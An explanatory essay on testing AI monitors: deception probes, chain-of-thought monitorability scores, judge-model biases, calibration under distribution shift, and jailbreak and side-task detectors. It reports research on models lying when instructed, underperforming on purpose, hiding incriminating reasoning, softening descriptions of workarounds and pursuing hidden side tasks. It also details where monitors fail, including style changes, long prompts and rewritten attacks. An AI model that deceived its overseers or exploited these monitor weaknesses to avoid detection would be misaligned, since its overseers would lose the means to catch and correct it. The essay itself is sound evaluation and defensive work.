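The easiest check is to train a simple text classifier on the same labels and the same split of the data. A common choice is a logistic regression on the word counts of each report, with more weight given to words that are rare in the other reports. If this classifier has an AUROC of 0.90 and the probe has 0.91, the probe may be responding to little more than vocabulary. The comparison doesn't prove this, because two classifiers can classify reports the same way using different features.

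The result also depends on what text the classifier receives. If it receives both the report and the log, it could score well by finding the contradiction between them, which is what the company wants a monitor to do. To look for confounds, the company should give it only material that ought to be uninformative, such as the report without the log, or just the report's length and formatting. A poor score then rules out only confounds that this classifier can detect. A classifier that uses only word counts, for instance, would miss a confound that depends on word order.

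*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) made this comparison on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under system prompts that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. Linear probes separated the two groups with AUROCs of at least 0.998. The word-based classifier scored only 0.48 to 0.56, so vocabulary can't explain the probes' success. But that classifier presumably read only the responses, since the system prompts would have revealed the labels. The activations at the end of a response also depend on the system prompt, so the probes had information that the baseline lacked.

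### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, two cases differ only in the target. The company could take a session in which the tests passed and edit the log so that they failed, which makes the agent's unchanged report of success false. A probe that detects only confident wording would give both versions the same score. The company can then calculate the share of pairs in which the false report scores higher; chance would give 50%. It should also edit an irrelevant line in other logs to check that the monitor isn't responding to the editing itself.

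Matching examples removes only the differences that researchers thought to match. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with pairs that differed only in the instruction. Both examples in a pair had the same factual statement as the response, but one system prompt told the model to be honest and the other told it to be deceptive. The team left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not respond to whether the statement was true. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts.

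### Varying the target and the confound separately

A two-by-two design measures both effects at once. Suppose the company's engineers collect 50 reports for each combination of accuracy and tone, and average the probe's scores:

| | Confident wording | Cautious wording |
|---|---|---|
| Report false | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Report accurate | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The probe scores a false report 0.08 higher than an accurate one with the same wording, but confident wording raises the score by 0.48 when accuracy is held fixed, an effect six times as large. If the scores for each combination of accuracy and wording have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the effect of falsehood is about 0.02 to 0.14.

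The problem would not show up in ordinary test data. Suppose that 90% of false reports and 20% of accurate ones use confident wording. The mean score is then 0.772 for false reports and 0.356 for accurate ones, but only 0.080 of that 0.416 gap comes from falsehood. If scores are roughly normally distributed within each combination of accuracy and wording, the probe's AUROC is 0.86 on the company's traffic but 0.61 among reports with the same wording.

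The effect of falsehood is the same in both columns. If it had been 0.40 among confident reports and zero among cautious ones, the probe would be detecting only confident falsehoods, and an average over the columns would not show this.

Cautious false reports and confident accurate ones may be scarce in the traffic. The company could have a language model rewrite existing reports to fill those cells, but it would then need to put the reports in all four cells through the same rewriting. Otherwise, the probe might respond to traces of the rewriting. With an activation probe, the agent's activations may also differ from those in real sessions because the agent didn't write the new text.

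Kumar's data contain part of such a table. The models may have answered correctly in 29% to 41% of their responses to prompts that asked for false answers. A probe for false answers should have scored these correct answers like honest ones. But on the largest model, the probe separated them from honest answers almost as well as it separated successful lies from honest answers, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively. The probe therefore seems to detect that the model has been told to lie, whether or not it does so. Kumar points out that it could also be detecting an intention to deceive that the model didn't carry out. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need lies that no prompt had asked for.

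### Changing the cause

Even a balanced table can mislead if some third feature differs between the rows. A stronger test is to change the cause of the behaviour and rerun the system. The company could copy a codebase, break a test in a random half of the copies, run an agent on each copy, and compare the scores. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, except for the broken test and its effects.

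A higher average score in the broken copies wouldn't show that the monitor detects false reports, because it might be responding to failing tests or to the longer sessions they cause. Some agents will report the failure honestly, and their transcripts should score low. But honest and false reports within the broken group aren't randomly assigned, so the company would still have to match them on length and difficulty.

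The company can also change the suspected confound and leave the target alone, and the scores should then stay the same. Kumar did this by asking the models to answer in eight styles, including slang, formal academic prose and poetry. Probes trained on plain answers lost much of their ability to detect the lying prompt. Their mean AUROC across the styles was 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, or about chance, on the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probes had learned.

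When Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data, the probes had mean AUROCs of 0.979 (4 billion parameters) and 0.983 (27 billion) on the other four. Varied training explains only part of the larger model's improvement from chance, because its new probe also used a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. Varied training alone therefore raised the score from 0.921 to 0.983 on the larger model, and from 0.916 to 0.979 on the smaller one. Kumar concludes that the collapse was entirely due to narrow training data, but on these figures the choice of layer made a larger difference. The improvement also doesn't show that the probe detects lying, because every style includes an instruction to lie, which the probe could be detecting instead.

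### Four explanations for a probe's success

Kumar also tested four hypotheses about what deception probes pick up:

- a single direction in the space of activations, common to all deception;
- a subspace made up of several directions;
- a cone, in which deception lies on one side only, so that the opposite of a deceptive direction isn't deceptive;
- the model's uncertainty about its next token, measured as entropy, with no special connection to deception.

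The last hypothesis is the easiest to test because its confound can be measured. The correlation between probe score and entropy was never stronger than 0.454, and removing the part of the signal that entropy could predict lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. A company could use the same method for session length or any other confound it can measure.

Kumar rejects the idea that a single direction separates honest from deceptive answers, partly because probes restricted to the main axis of variation in the activations scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five axes scored at least 0.91. This is weak evidence, because an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction and scored at least 0.998. The separating direction need not be the one along which activations vary most.

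Tests on other datasets give better grounds for doubting a common direction. On the largest model, the probe trained on factual answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on examples from MASK, the honesty benchmark, so it scored the honest response above the dishonest one in about 85% of pairs. On the 12-billion model, the same test gave 0.753. Retraining the probes at the best layer for each target dataset brought Kumar no improvement on average, which suggests that an unsuitable layer wasn't the cause. However, the averages in that follow-up don't quite match the main results. The follow-up gives a mean of 0.602 for the original probes on the largest model, whereas the individual figures average 0.418.

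The evidence on the other two hypotheses is weaker. Several axes used together worked well, but none could be distinguished from what random relabelling would produce, so Kumar calls the subspace weakly supported and the cone unresolved.

A forum author found a similar reversal in a small test of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on role-played deception had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on deliberate underperformance, which means they ranked most pairs in the wrong order. The role-play data was free dialogue and the underperformance data was multiple-choice answers, so the difference in format may explain the reversal. A larger model also wrote all the responses, so it is unclear what the small models' activations should have shown. Reversing the scores would have put most pairs in the right order, but knowing to do so required labels from the underperformance data.

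### Different kinds of deception

Poor transfer can also mean that datasets with the same label contain different things. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. For every dataset, at least one targeted probe did better than a probe trained with generic instructions, by 0.108 AUROC on average. Detection of lies told under pressure in MASK improved the most, from 0.374 to 0.697. On a dataset where the generic probe already scored 0.984, the gain was 0.001.

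These gains are probably overestimated, because the team picked the best of many probes for each dataset using the same data it reported results on. The large gain on lies told under pressure is less likely to be due to luck. The 16 probes were also less varied than their names suggest. Scores from six of them, including those for white lies, forgery and exaggeration, correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.97.

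Natarajan and colleagues recommend building probes for particular threats instead of looking for a universal one. Following this advice, the coding company would build a probe for false claims of success and test it on such claims, without assuming that it also detects concealment or flattery. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a deception probe may also miss a harmful model that believes what it says.

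### The gain over a text monitor

A probe can pass all these tests and still be of little use if a text monitor already catches the same cases. What matters to a company that has a judge model is

gain = recall(judge + probe) − recall(judge alone)

with both set to the same false-positive rate. Suppose the judge alone catches 300 of the month's 500 false reports with 700 false alarms, and the two together catch 330 with the same number. The gain is six percentage points, however impressive the probe's own AUROC.

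Small test sets can't measure a gain of this size. With 60 labelled false reports, the combination might catch seven that the judge misses and miss three that the judge catches. If neither monitor were better, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Avi Parrack and colleagues measured how much deception probes add to text monitors by comparing monitors with and without them. Natarajan and colleagues report that this work confirmed that the probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. Kumar describes the advantage over text-only methods as modest. Kumar's own "boost" of 0.44 to 0.52 is instead the difference between the probe alone and the word-count classifier alone. Because that baseline is so weak, a large difference is little evidence of what the probe would add to a capable judge. Gao's test of monitors with and without access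 to activations is closer to the comparison an operator needs.

### Planted causes

The hard part of testing a chain-of-thought monitor is knowing what influenced the model's answer, so researchers introduce an influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question many times, with and without a hint, such as a claim that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model chooses D more often with the hint, the hint must have influenced some of the answers, and researchers can check whether the monitor finds evidence of this in the written reasoning.

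Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI developed this into a measurement in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). They call a model monitorable to the extent that a monitor can use what it sees to predict some property of the model's behaviour. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since even perfectly informative reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

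Let X be 1 if the hint is present, Y be 1 if the model gives the hinted answer, and Z be 1 if the monitor concludes that the hint influenced it. The total effect of the hint is

TE = P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)

Suppose a model guesses among four options, so it picks D 25% of the time without the hint. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, which gives D in 85% of runs. The total effect is 0.60. Among the runs that ended in D, the share that must be due to the hint is at least

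R = TE / P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.60 / 0.85 ≈ 0.71

The true share here is 0.80/0.85, or 94%, but in a real experiment nobody could see which answers were guesses. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor full marks for recall if it flags at least the minimum share:

TPRₘ꜀ = min(1, P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) / R)

This score is generous. If the monitor flagged 65% of the D answers, it would score 0.92, although it could have caught at most 69% of the answers that the hint really caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) treats recall in such tests as something that can be bounded from below as well as from above. If z is the share flagged, some of the flags may have landed on answers that the hint didn't cause, so

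1 − (1 − z)/R ≤ recall ≤ z/R

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. In the example, recall is between 0.50 and 0.92. The gap closes when the model never gives the hinted answer unprompted, because R is then 1. Open-ended questions are better than multiple choice for this reason.

A monitor that blamed the hint every time would have perfect recall, so the overall score also includes specificity in both conditions:

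g-mean² = TPRₘ꜀ · √(TNR₁ · TNR₀)

TNR₁ is the share of unhinted answers that the monitor leaves unflagged when the hint was present, and TNR₀ is the share of all runs it leaves unflagged when the hint was absent. The researchers tell the monitor in both conditions that the model saw the hint, so it can't use the hint's presence as a clue. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score from another benchmark, MonitorBench, that has the same recall term but no term for false alarms, so by itself it would reward a monitor that always attributes the answer to the hint.

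A monitor could also flag every run in which the reasoning mentions the hint and the answer matches it, without judging whether one led to the other. Guan and colleagues wrote examples by hand in which the model mentions the hint but reaches the answer independently, and their monitor rarely flagged these examples.

### When the planted cause has no effect

The method fails if the hint doesn't change the answer. OpenAI's researchers originally kept every question whose estimated effect was above zero. With 30 runs per condition and an answer that the model gives half the time with or without the hint, the estimate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and nearly half of all hints with no effect will appear to have one. The monitor's score then drops because it didn't detect an influence that wasn't there.

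In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues corrected this by splitting the runs. They used 60% of them to decide whether the effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and computed the score on the rest. Using the same runs for both steps would favour questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect. Only about 2.5% of useless hints should pass the new filter, but it also excludes weak influences. With 18 runs per condition, a hint has to shift a mid-range answer rate by about 30 percentage points to pass.

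The correction changed one finding. In a test of deliberate underperformance, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. After filtering, fewer than 10% of the questions still showed a reliable effect at that stage, too few to report a score. The model had mostly stopped responding to the planted incentive, so there was little effect for a monitor to find in its reasoning.

### What OpenAI measured

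OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations, only some of which use planted causes. Others use problems that experts believe can be solved only with certain theorems, or tasks where the outcome proves that the model cheated. Some of the planted causes are more natural than a professor's hint. In one medical test, the researchers add a patient's own diagnosis to the case notes. In another, they remove a section of the notes and then restore it.

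For tests without a planted cause, g-mean² is recall times specificity, and random guessing scores 0.25. It doesn't depend on the base rate, which helps when comparing models that misbehave at different rates. But it is a poor guide to how much of a review queue will be real misbehavior. The coding company's monitor, with 60% recall and a 0.70% false-positive rate, scores 0.596. A monitor with 65% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would score higher, at 0.618, but its precision would be 6%, compared with 30% for the company's monitor.

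*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI's summary of its research, reports that most of the reasoning models tested were fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on a test of whether reasoning reveals that a model is siding with the user in a moral dispute. With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, the reasoning alone was much more informative than the actions and final answers alone. Monitors that saw all three generally did best. Models that reasoned longer were easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement-learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability.

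To check the suite, the researchers trained a model to write uninformative reasoning, and the model's score dropped sharply. A narrower version of this training lowered the score in only one of the 13 evaluations, so a test that covers one kind of influence could easily miss a change in another.

None of these tests requires the reasoning to be a complete account of how the model reached its answer. A model that multiplies long numbers without writing out that 2 × 2 = 4 has left out part of its computation, but a monitor that knows the fact can still follow the reasoning. Even a complete account doesn't help a monitor that can't interpret it. Guan and colleagues therefore test whether the monitor's judgement is right, not whether the reasoning is faithful in every detail.

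### The monitorability of GPT-6 Astra

In its *Safety overview* (September 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI's concern that such models could escape notice is based largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

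OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results from the ordinary tests, which had no such instructions. Astra scored lower than Sol for most reasoning lengths, both when the monitor was given only the reasoning and when it was given everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor was given only actions and answers. Much of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. The gap persisted in the test with the patient's diagnosis, where the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning contained a medical justification that looked independent of that opinion.

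OpenAI read individual transcripts and found that some score differences had little to do with how open the models were. On one test, Sol's lower action-only score came mainly from two missed cases. Sol also served as the monitor for both models, which may have biased the results in its favor. Guan and colleagues had warned that OpenAI's monitors might find the reasoning of OpenAI's own models easier to interpret because of shared habits of expression. If a model is best at reading its own reasoning, that could explain part of Sol's advantage over Astra. Using a monitor from another developer would help settle this.

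### Length, order and wording in judge models

The company can test any judge model the same way, by changing a feature of the transcript or prompt that should be irrelevant and counting how often the verdict changes. It first needs to run the judge twice on identical input, because verdicts can vary by chance. If 4% of verdicts change on a plain repeat and 10% change after a paraphrase, the paraphrase accounts for roughly six percentage points of the changes.

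Length is hard to test because a longer transcript can contain more evidence. The company could add routine steps, irrelevant to the report's accuracy, to the transcripts of both false and accurate reports. If both groups' scores rise, the judge is scoring transcripts higher for being longer. If only the false reports' scores fall, the judge is missing evidence in the longer transcripts. OpenAI found an example of the second problem when it reviewed its monitor's errors. In the two cases that Sol's action-only score depended on, the monitor had mixed up details such as whether the user's approval came before or after the code ran. The monitor also wrongly flagged reasoning that described shortcuts the model had tried and then undone.

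Order matters most when a judge compares two items. Suppose the company shows a judge 200 pairs of reports and asks which is more misleading, then repeats the test with each pair swapped. A judge with consistent preferences would choose the first item in exactly 200 of the 400 readings. If it chooses the first item 260 times, its verdict must have depended on position in at least 60 pairs. The company can discard those pairs or call them ties. If a judge rates one transcript at a time, the company can test for order effects by putting the log before the report and then after it, or by reversing the order of the rating options.

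The wording of the transcript or of the judge's own instructions can affect the judge. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas Sol more often said openly that it was getting around a constraint. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower score on short reasoning in these tasks mostly to where the monitor drew the line, and partly to this milder language. The company could test for the effect by rewriting descriptions of identical actions in blunt and mild terms. Hopkins and colleagues' comparison of two lie-detection prompts showed that the instructions matter too. A judge's error rates therefore apply only to one model with one prompt, and the company should measure them again if it rewrites the question or the rating scale.

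## Testing whether the calibration holds on new data and new models

Suppose the company fits its monitor on spring transcripts and tests it on other transcripts from the same weeks. By autumn, the company has new clients who run longer sessions, and its agents use a new model. What has changed determines whether the old threshold and probabilities still hold, and whether fixing them requires new labels.

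### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while each type of input behaves as before. Suppose 80,000 of the company's 100,000 transcripts come from short sessions and 20,000 from long ones. The monitor wrongly flags about 0.2% of the short ones and 2.7% of the long ones, which gives 700 false alarms. Of its 300 correct flags, 240 are in short sessions and 60 in long ones. If half of next month's sessions are long and nothing else changes, the monitor will still make 300 correct flags, but false alarms will rise to 1,450 and precision will fall from 30% to 17%.

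The company can work this out without labelling anything new. It gives each old labelled transcript the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old and p_new are the shares of that type of transcript before and after the change. Here each short transcript counts 0.5/0.8, or 0.625 times, and each long one 2.5 times. The company then recomputes its error rates and refits its probability map with these weights. No weight can help with a type of transcript that the old labels don't include.

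The company needs only harmless transcripts from the new month to reset the threshold. When the behaviour is rare, unlabelled transcripts work almost as well, because nearly all of them are harmless. At a base rate of 0.5%, a threshold that flags 1% of all transcripts can't wrongly flag more than 1.005% of the harmless ones. This shortcut works badly when the company allows very few false alarms. If it allowed only 33 a month and set the threshold so that 33 transcripts exceeded it, many of those would probably be real cases, and the threshold would be too high.

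Under label shift, the base rate changes but the score distributions for false reports and for accurate reports stay the same. If the base rate doubled to 1%, the monitor's recall, false-positive rate and AUROC would not change. Precision would rise from 30% to 46%, and the old probabilities would be too low. The base-rate correction to the odds fixes the probabilities but requires the new base rate. The company can estimate that rate from the share of transcripts flagged, provided that the error rates are unchanged.

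In concept shift, the relation between the score and the target changes. The new agents might word their false reports more cautiously, so that a report scoring 0.3 is now as likely to be false as one scoring 0.8 used to be. Ranking, recall and false alarms can all change, and the old labels contain no information about how.

| Shift | What stays fixed | What breaks | Correction | New labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
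| Covariate | Behaviour of each type of input | Overall error rates, threshold, precision | Reweight old labels; reset threshold on new harmless cases | Few or none, if old labels cover every type |
| Label | Scores within real and within harmless cases | Probabilities, precision | Base-rate correction | None, if the error rates are unchanged |
| Concept | Nothing the company can rely on | Possibly everything, including ranking | Refit or retrain | Yes |

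The scores alone can't establish which shift has occurred, but they allow a partial check for label shift. If only the proportion of false reports has changed, the new distribution of scores must be a mix of the old distributions for false and accurate reports. If no mix fits, something else has changed. A good fit is weaker evidence for label shift, because another shift could produce the same mix by coincidence.

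If the company doesn't record session length, the extra false alarms from long sessions will look like a change in what the score means, and the company will need new labels to correct for them.

### Opposite errors in subgroups

In the original month, 30% of the monitor's flags were correct, but the share was 60% in short sessions (240 of 400) and 10% in long ones (60 of 600). If a monitor gave every flagged transcript a probability of 30%, its point would lie exactly on the diagonal of a reliability diagram, even though that probability would be half the true rate for short sessions and three times the rate for long ones.

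These errors cancel only while the mix of sessions stays the same. When half the sessions are long, the overall rate among flagged transcripts falls to 17%, so the 30% is wrong on average too. If the monitor had given 60% to flagged short sessions and 10% to flagged long ones, both figures would have stayed correct. Calibration within subgroups therefore protects against changes in the mix of those subgroups.

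Fitting a separate map for each group works when the groups don't overlap. But a transcript can come from a long session, in the Rust programming language, for a particular client, and three separate maps would give it three probabilities. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a single probability that is right in every group on a chosen list. For each group G and each predicted probability v,

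| E[Y | p(X) = v, X ∈ G] − v | ≤ ε

where Y is 1 for a false report, p(X) is the monitor's probability and ε is the permitted error. So among long sessions with a predicted probability of 30%, about 30% should contain false reports, and the same should hold among Rust sessions and among that client's sessions. The usual algorithm looks for a group and a probability level where the average error exceeds ε, shifts the predictions there, and repeats until it finds no more. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process ends.

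The main drawback is the number of labels needed. Estimating a rate near 30% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 labels. Ten groups with five probability levels each make 50 cells, which would need about 4,000 labels if no label counted towards more than one group. Practical definitions therefore allow larger errors in small groups. The method also can't correct errors in a group that nobody listed.

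A monitor's recall on each family of attacks, at the threshold in use, measures how well it detects that family. Calibration isn't a useful test of this, because every case in the family is a real attack.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested for both problems, a change in harmless inputs and uneven coverage of attacks. They evaluated four detectors that use a model's internal computations on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 12 families of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it would otherwise refuse. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless, and flags unusual patterns. The others were a linear probe, GradSafe and HiddenDetect. As a baseline, the team used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to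 a language model.

The team set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of messages from real chatbot users. On ToxicChat, MTK's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2% across the four models. The rates for the linear probe, GradSafe and perplexity also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect's did on three of them. On WildChat, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

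Chance doesn't explain these results. The team calculated that with 200 calibration prompts, chance alone would seldom push the false-alarm rate above about 9%, and most of the results were higher. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold. The supposedly harmless messages may have included hidden attacks, but removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

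The more likely cause is that Dolly prompts score lower than real messages. MTK and the linear probe also use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which may lower their scores for Dolly prompts further. Thresholds transferred better, though not perfectly, between the two collections of real messages.

Resetting the thresholds on real messages largely solved this problem. MTK then flagged between 3.2% and 5.4% of fresh harmless prompts from ToxicChat. But detection rates fell. On Vicuna, one of the four chat models, the linear probe with the Dolly threshold had an average recall of 77% across the attack families, but it also flagged 16% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. After recalibration, its average recall was 40%, so much of its apparent success had come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

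The averages also don't show the large differences between families. For MTK on Llama-2, the SAA family had an AUROC of 0.942 but a recall of only 11.4% at the recalibrated threshold. When the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, recall reached 100%.

An AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of harmless prompts score higher than an SAA prompt. If nearly all SAA prompts score within a narrow band around that level, lowering the threshold from just above the band to just below it changes the result from missing almost all of them to catching them all. The two false-positive rates correspond to 27 and 38 of the 500 harmless test prompts, so recall rose from 11% to 100% with 11 more false alarms. The SAA prompts all made the same underlying request, which could have bunched their scores. But Tehabsim and colleagues also built a version with 850 different requests, and recall was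 still only 11.2%.

A slightly different calibration sample could change the Llama-2 result completely. Other misses were more stable. For example, MTK's recall for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.2%, despite an AUROC of 0.918. The weak spots also varied between models. MTK caught 94% of the AutoDAN family on Llama-2 but 11% on Mistral. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a recall below 20%. With a false-positive budget of 1%, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% recall across the families. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest mean AUROC, 0.962, but averaged 17.4% recall.

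A new threshold can't fix a detector that ranks a family of attacks badly. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, so it scored most of those attacks below most harmless prompts. Perplexity caught every SAA prompt at the 1% budget on three of the four models. On those three models, though, its average detection rate across all families was only 12% to 17%. Combining the two kinds of signal could help.

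Adding examples of a missed attack can also improve detection of that attack, but it may weaken detection of others. The team replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks and set a new threshold. On Llama-3, recall for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Substituting ordinary malicious prompts left SAA recall at 0.2%, so the content of the new examples caused the gain. On Mistral, the same change reduced SAA recall from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who adds examples of one attack therefore has to retest every other family.

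These results cover small models from 2023 and 2024, and published attacks that were not designed to evade the detectors. Deliberate evasion would probably make detection worse. The team made its own adaptations of GradSafe for three of the models and of HiddenDetect for all of them, so the results are not a ranking of the methods.

### Gemini probes on inputs of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose test data that differed from their training data. Their probes detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The training mixture had 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were multi-turn attacks and none were very long prompts. The team chose thresholds using harmless prompts that did not involve coding, then tested the probes on harmless coding prompts.

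The tests also included known jailbreaks, attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, and prompts that combined a request with whole code repositories. The harmless repository prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts because they shared a request with the training data.

| Error | Averaging linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
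|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On long prompts, an attention probe can suffer the same dilution as the averaging linear probe. It learns to weight some tokens more than others, but the weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can drown out the attack even if each gets a tiny weight. Kramár and colleagues say this probe raises too many alarms on long prompts, but in their results it raised none on the harmless ones and missed most of the attacks.

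The selected probe averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the maximum, so an attack's scores are averaged only with those of nearby tokens. But taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they have more windows that could score high by accident. If one harmless window in a million exceeded the threshold, independently of the others, a 500-token prompt would have a 0.05% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt a 59% chance. Averaging over ten tokens first makes accidental high scores rarer than taking the maximum over single tokens would.

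Training on long prompts also worked. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. So the failure came from combining short training data with a pooling method that doesn't extend to longer prompts, and changing either could fix it. The new pooling method helped much less with the other shifts. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the rewritten ones.

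To improve accuracy further, Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that treats prompts scoring below a lower threshold as harmless and those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared systems by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The weighted error was 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash. The best cascade had a lower error than either, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. They report sending 8% of prompts to Flash in one place and about 3% in another. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

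The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. Most of the 95% intervals overlap, and the team picked the best setting from a curve of errors on the test data, which slightly favours the cascade. The probes' intervals also show only how much the result would vary if the team trained another 100 versions from random starting points and again chose the best on validation data. They leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of test cases, which is sometimes large and is what Flash's intervals show. Every false-positive rate reported for harmless multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so that set probably had only 61 conversations, and the selected probe's 11.5% rate would be seven false positives.

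The differences between architectures are better established. In every bootstrap sample, the selected probe had a lower weighted error than the averaging linear probe. For typical training runs, choosing a better architecture reduced the error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while picking the best of 100 runs usually reduced it by only about 0.3 percentage points. The run that did best on the test data was often much better than the one the team had picked. This suggests that the validation data, which lacked most of the shifts, poorly predicted which probes would withstand them.

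### Training on 28 families of falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a probe can work far from its training data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 28 families of transcripts. Nineteen add a follow-up question to transcripts from existing datasets, and five contain lies that models told in games, under instructions or under pressure. The other four cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting the result of an earlier tool call. The team controlled for the transcripts' length and number of messages so that a probe could not rely on either.

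To monitor an agent, they append a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They run the probe once with "No" supplied as the answer and once with "Yes", then take the difference between the two scores. This cancels out anything that affects both scores equally, such as the topic of the task. The probe reads activations from six layers, but only at the tokens of the appended question and answer.

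The main test used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents do an ordinary task and, in half the runs, also pursue a hidden side task. The probe had to pick out the steps from the start of the side task onwards. On Qwen3.5-397B, a probe trained on FIBS reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor, which received the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

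The differences were larger at a 1% false-positive rate. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe caught 73% of the side-task steps in SHADE-Arena. Across the two benchmarks, its detection rate for that agent was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor using Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

However, text monitors sometimes caught more than the best probe, although Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the probes outperformed every text monitor. When Kimi K3 was the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the steps at the 1% rate and the best probe caught 64.5%. At a 5% rate with Nemotron-3 Ultra as the agent, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 89% and the best probe 79%. Several text monitors caught nothing at the 1% rate because they gave the highest suspicion score to more than 1% of harmless steps, so no threshold was strict enough. This happened partly because the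 team counted a refusal to answer as maximum suspicion, and it does not reflect how well the monitors rank steps.

The team set each detector's threshold on the same harmless steps it used to report results, which guarantees the 1% false positive rate. The recall figures therefore measure what each detector could catch if the operator already knew the right threshold for these scenarios. They don't show whether a threshold chosen beforehand would keep the rate at 1% in a new scenario, which is where the jailbreak detectors failed. The team also used a more specific follow-up question on BashArena, because the SHADE-Arena question gave false positives in BashArena's longer episodes. The change raised AUROC on BashArena by up to 0.12, so the choice of question also benefited from seeing the test data.

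The 1% false-positive rate is also per step, and honest runs of Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps. If false positives were independent across steps, about 27% of honest runs would contain at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full 153,000 rows, though the later gains were mostly small. On Qwen3.5-397B, going from 39,000 rows to the full set raised AUROC by 0.003 to 0.010, depending on the type of probe.

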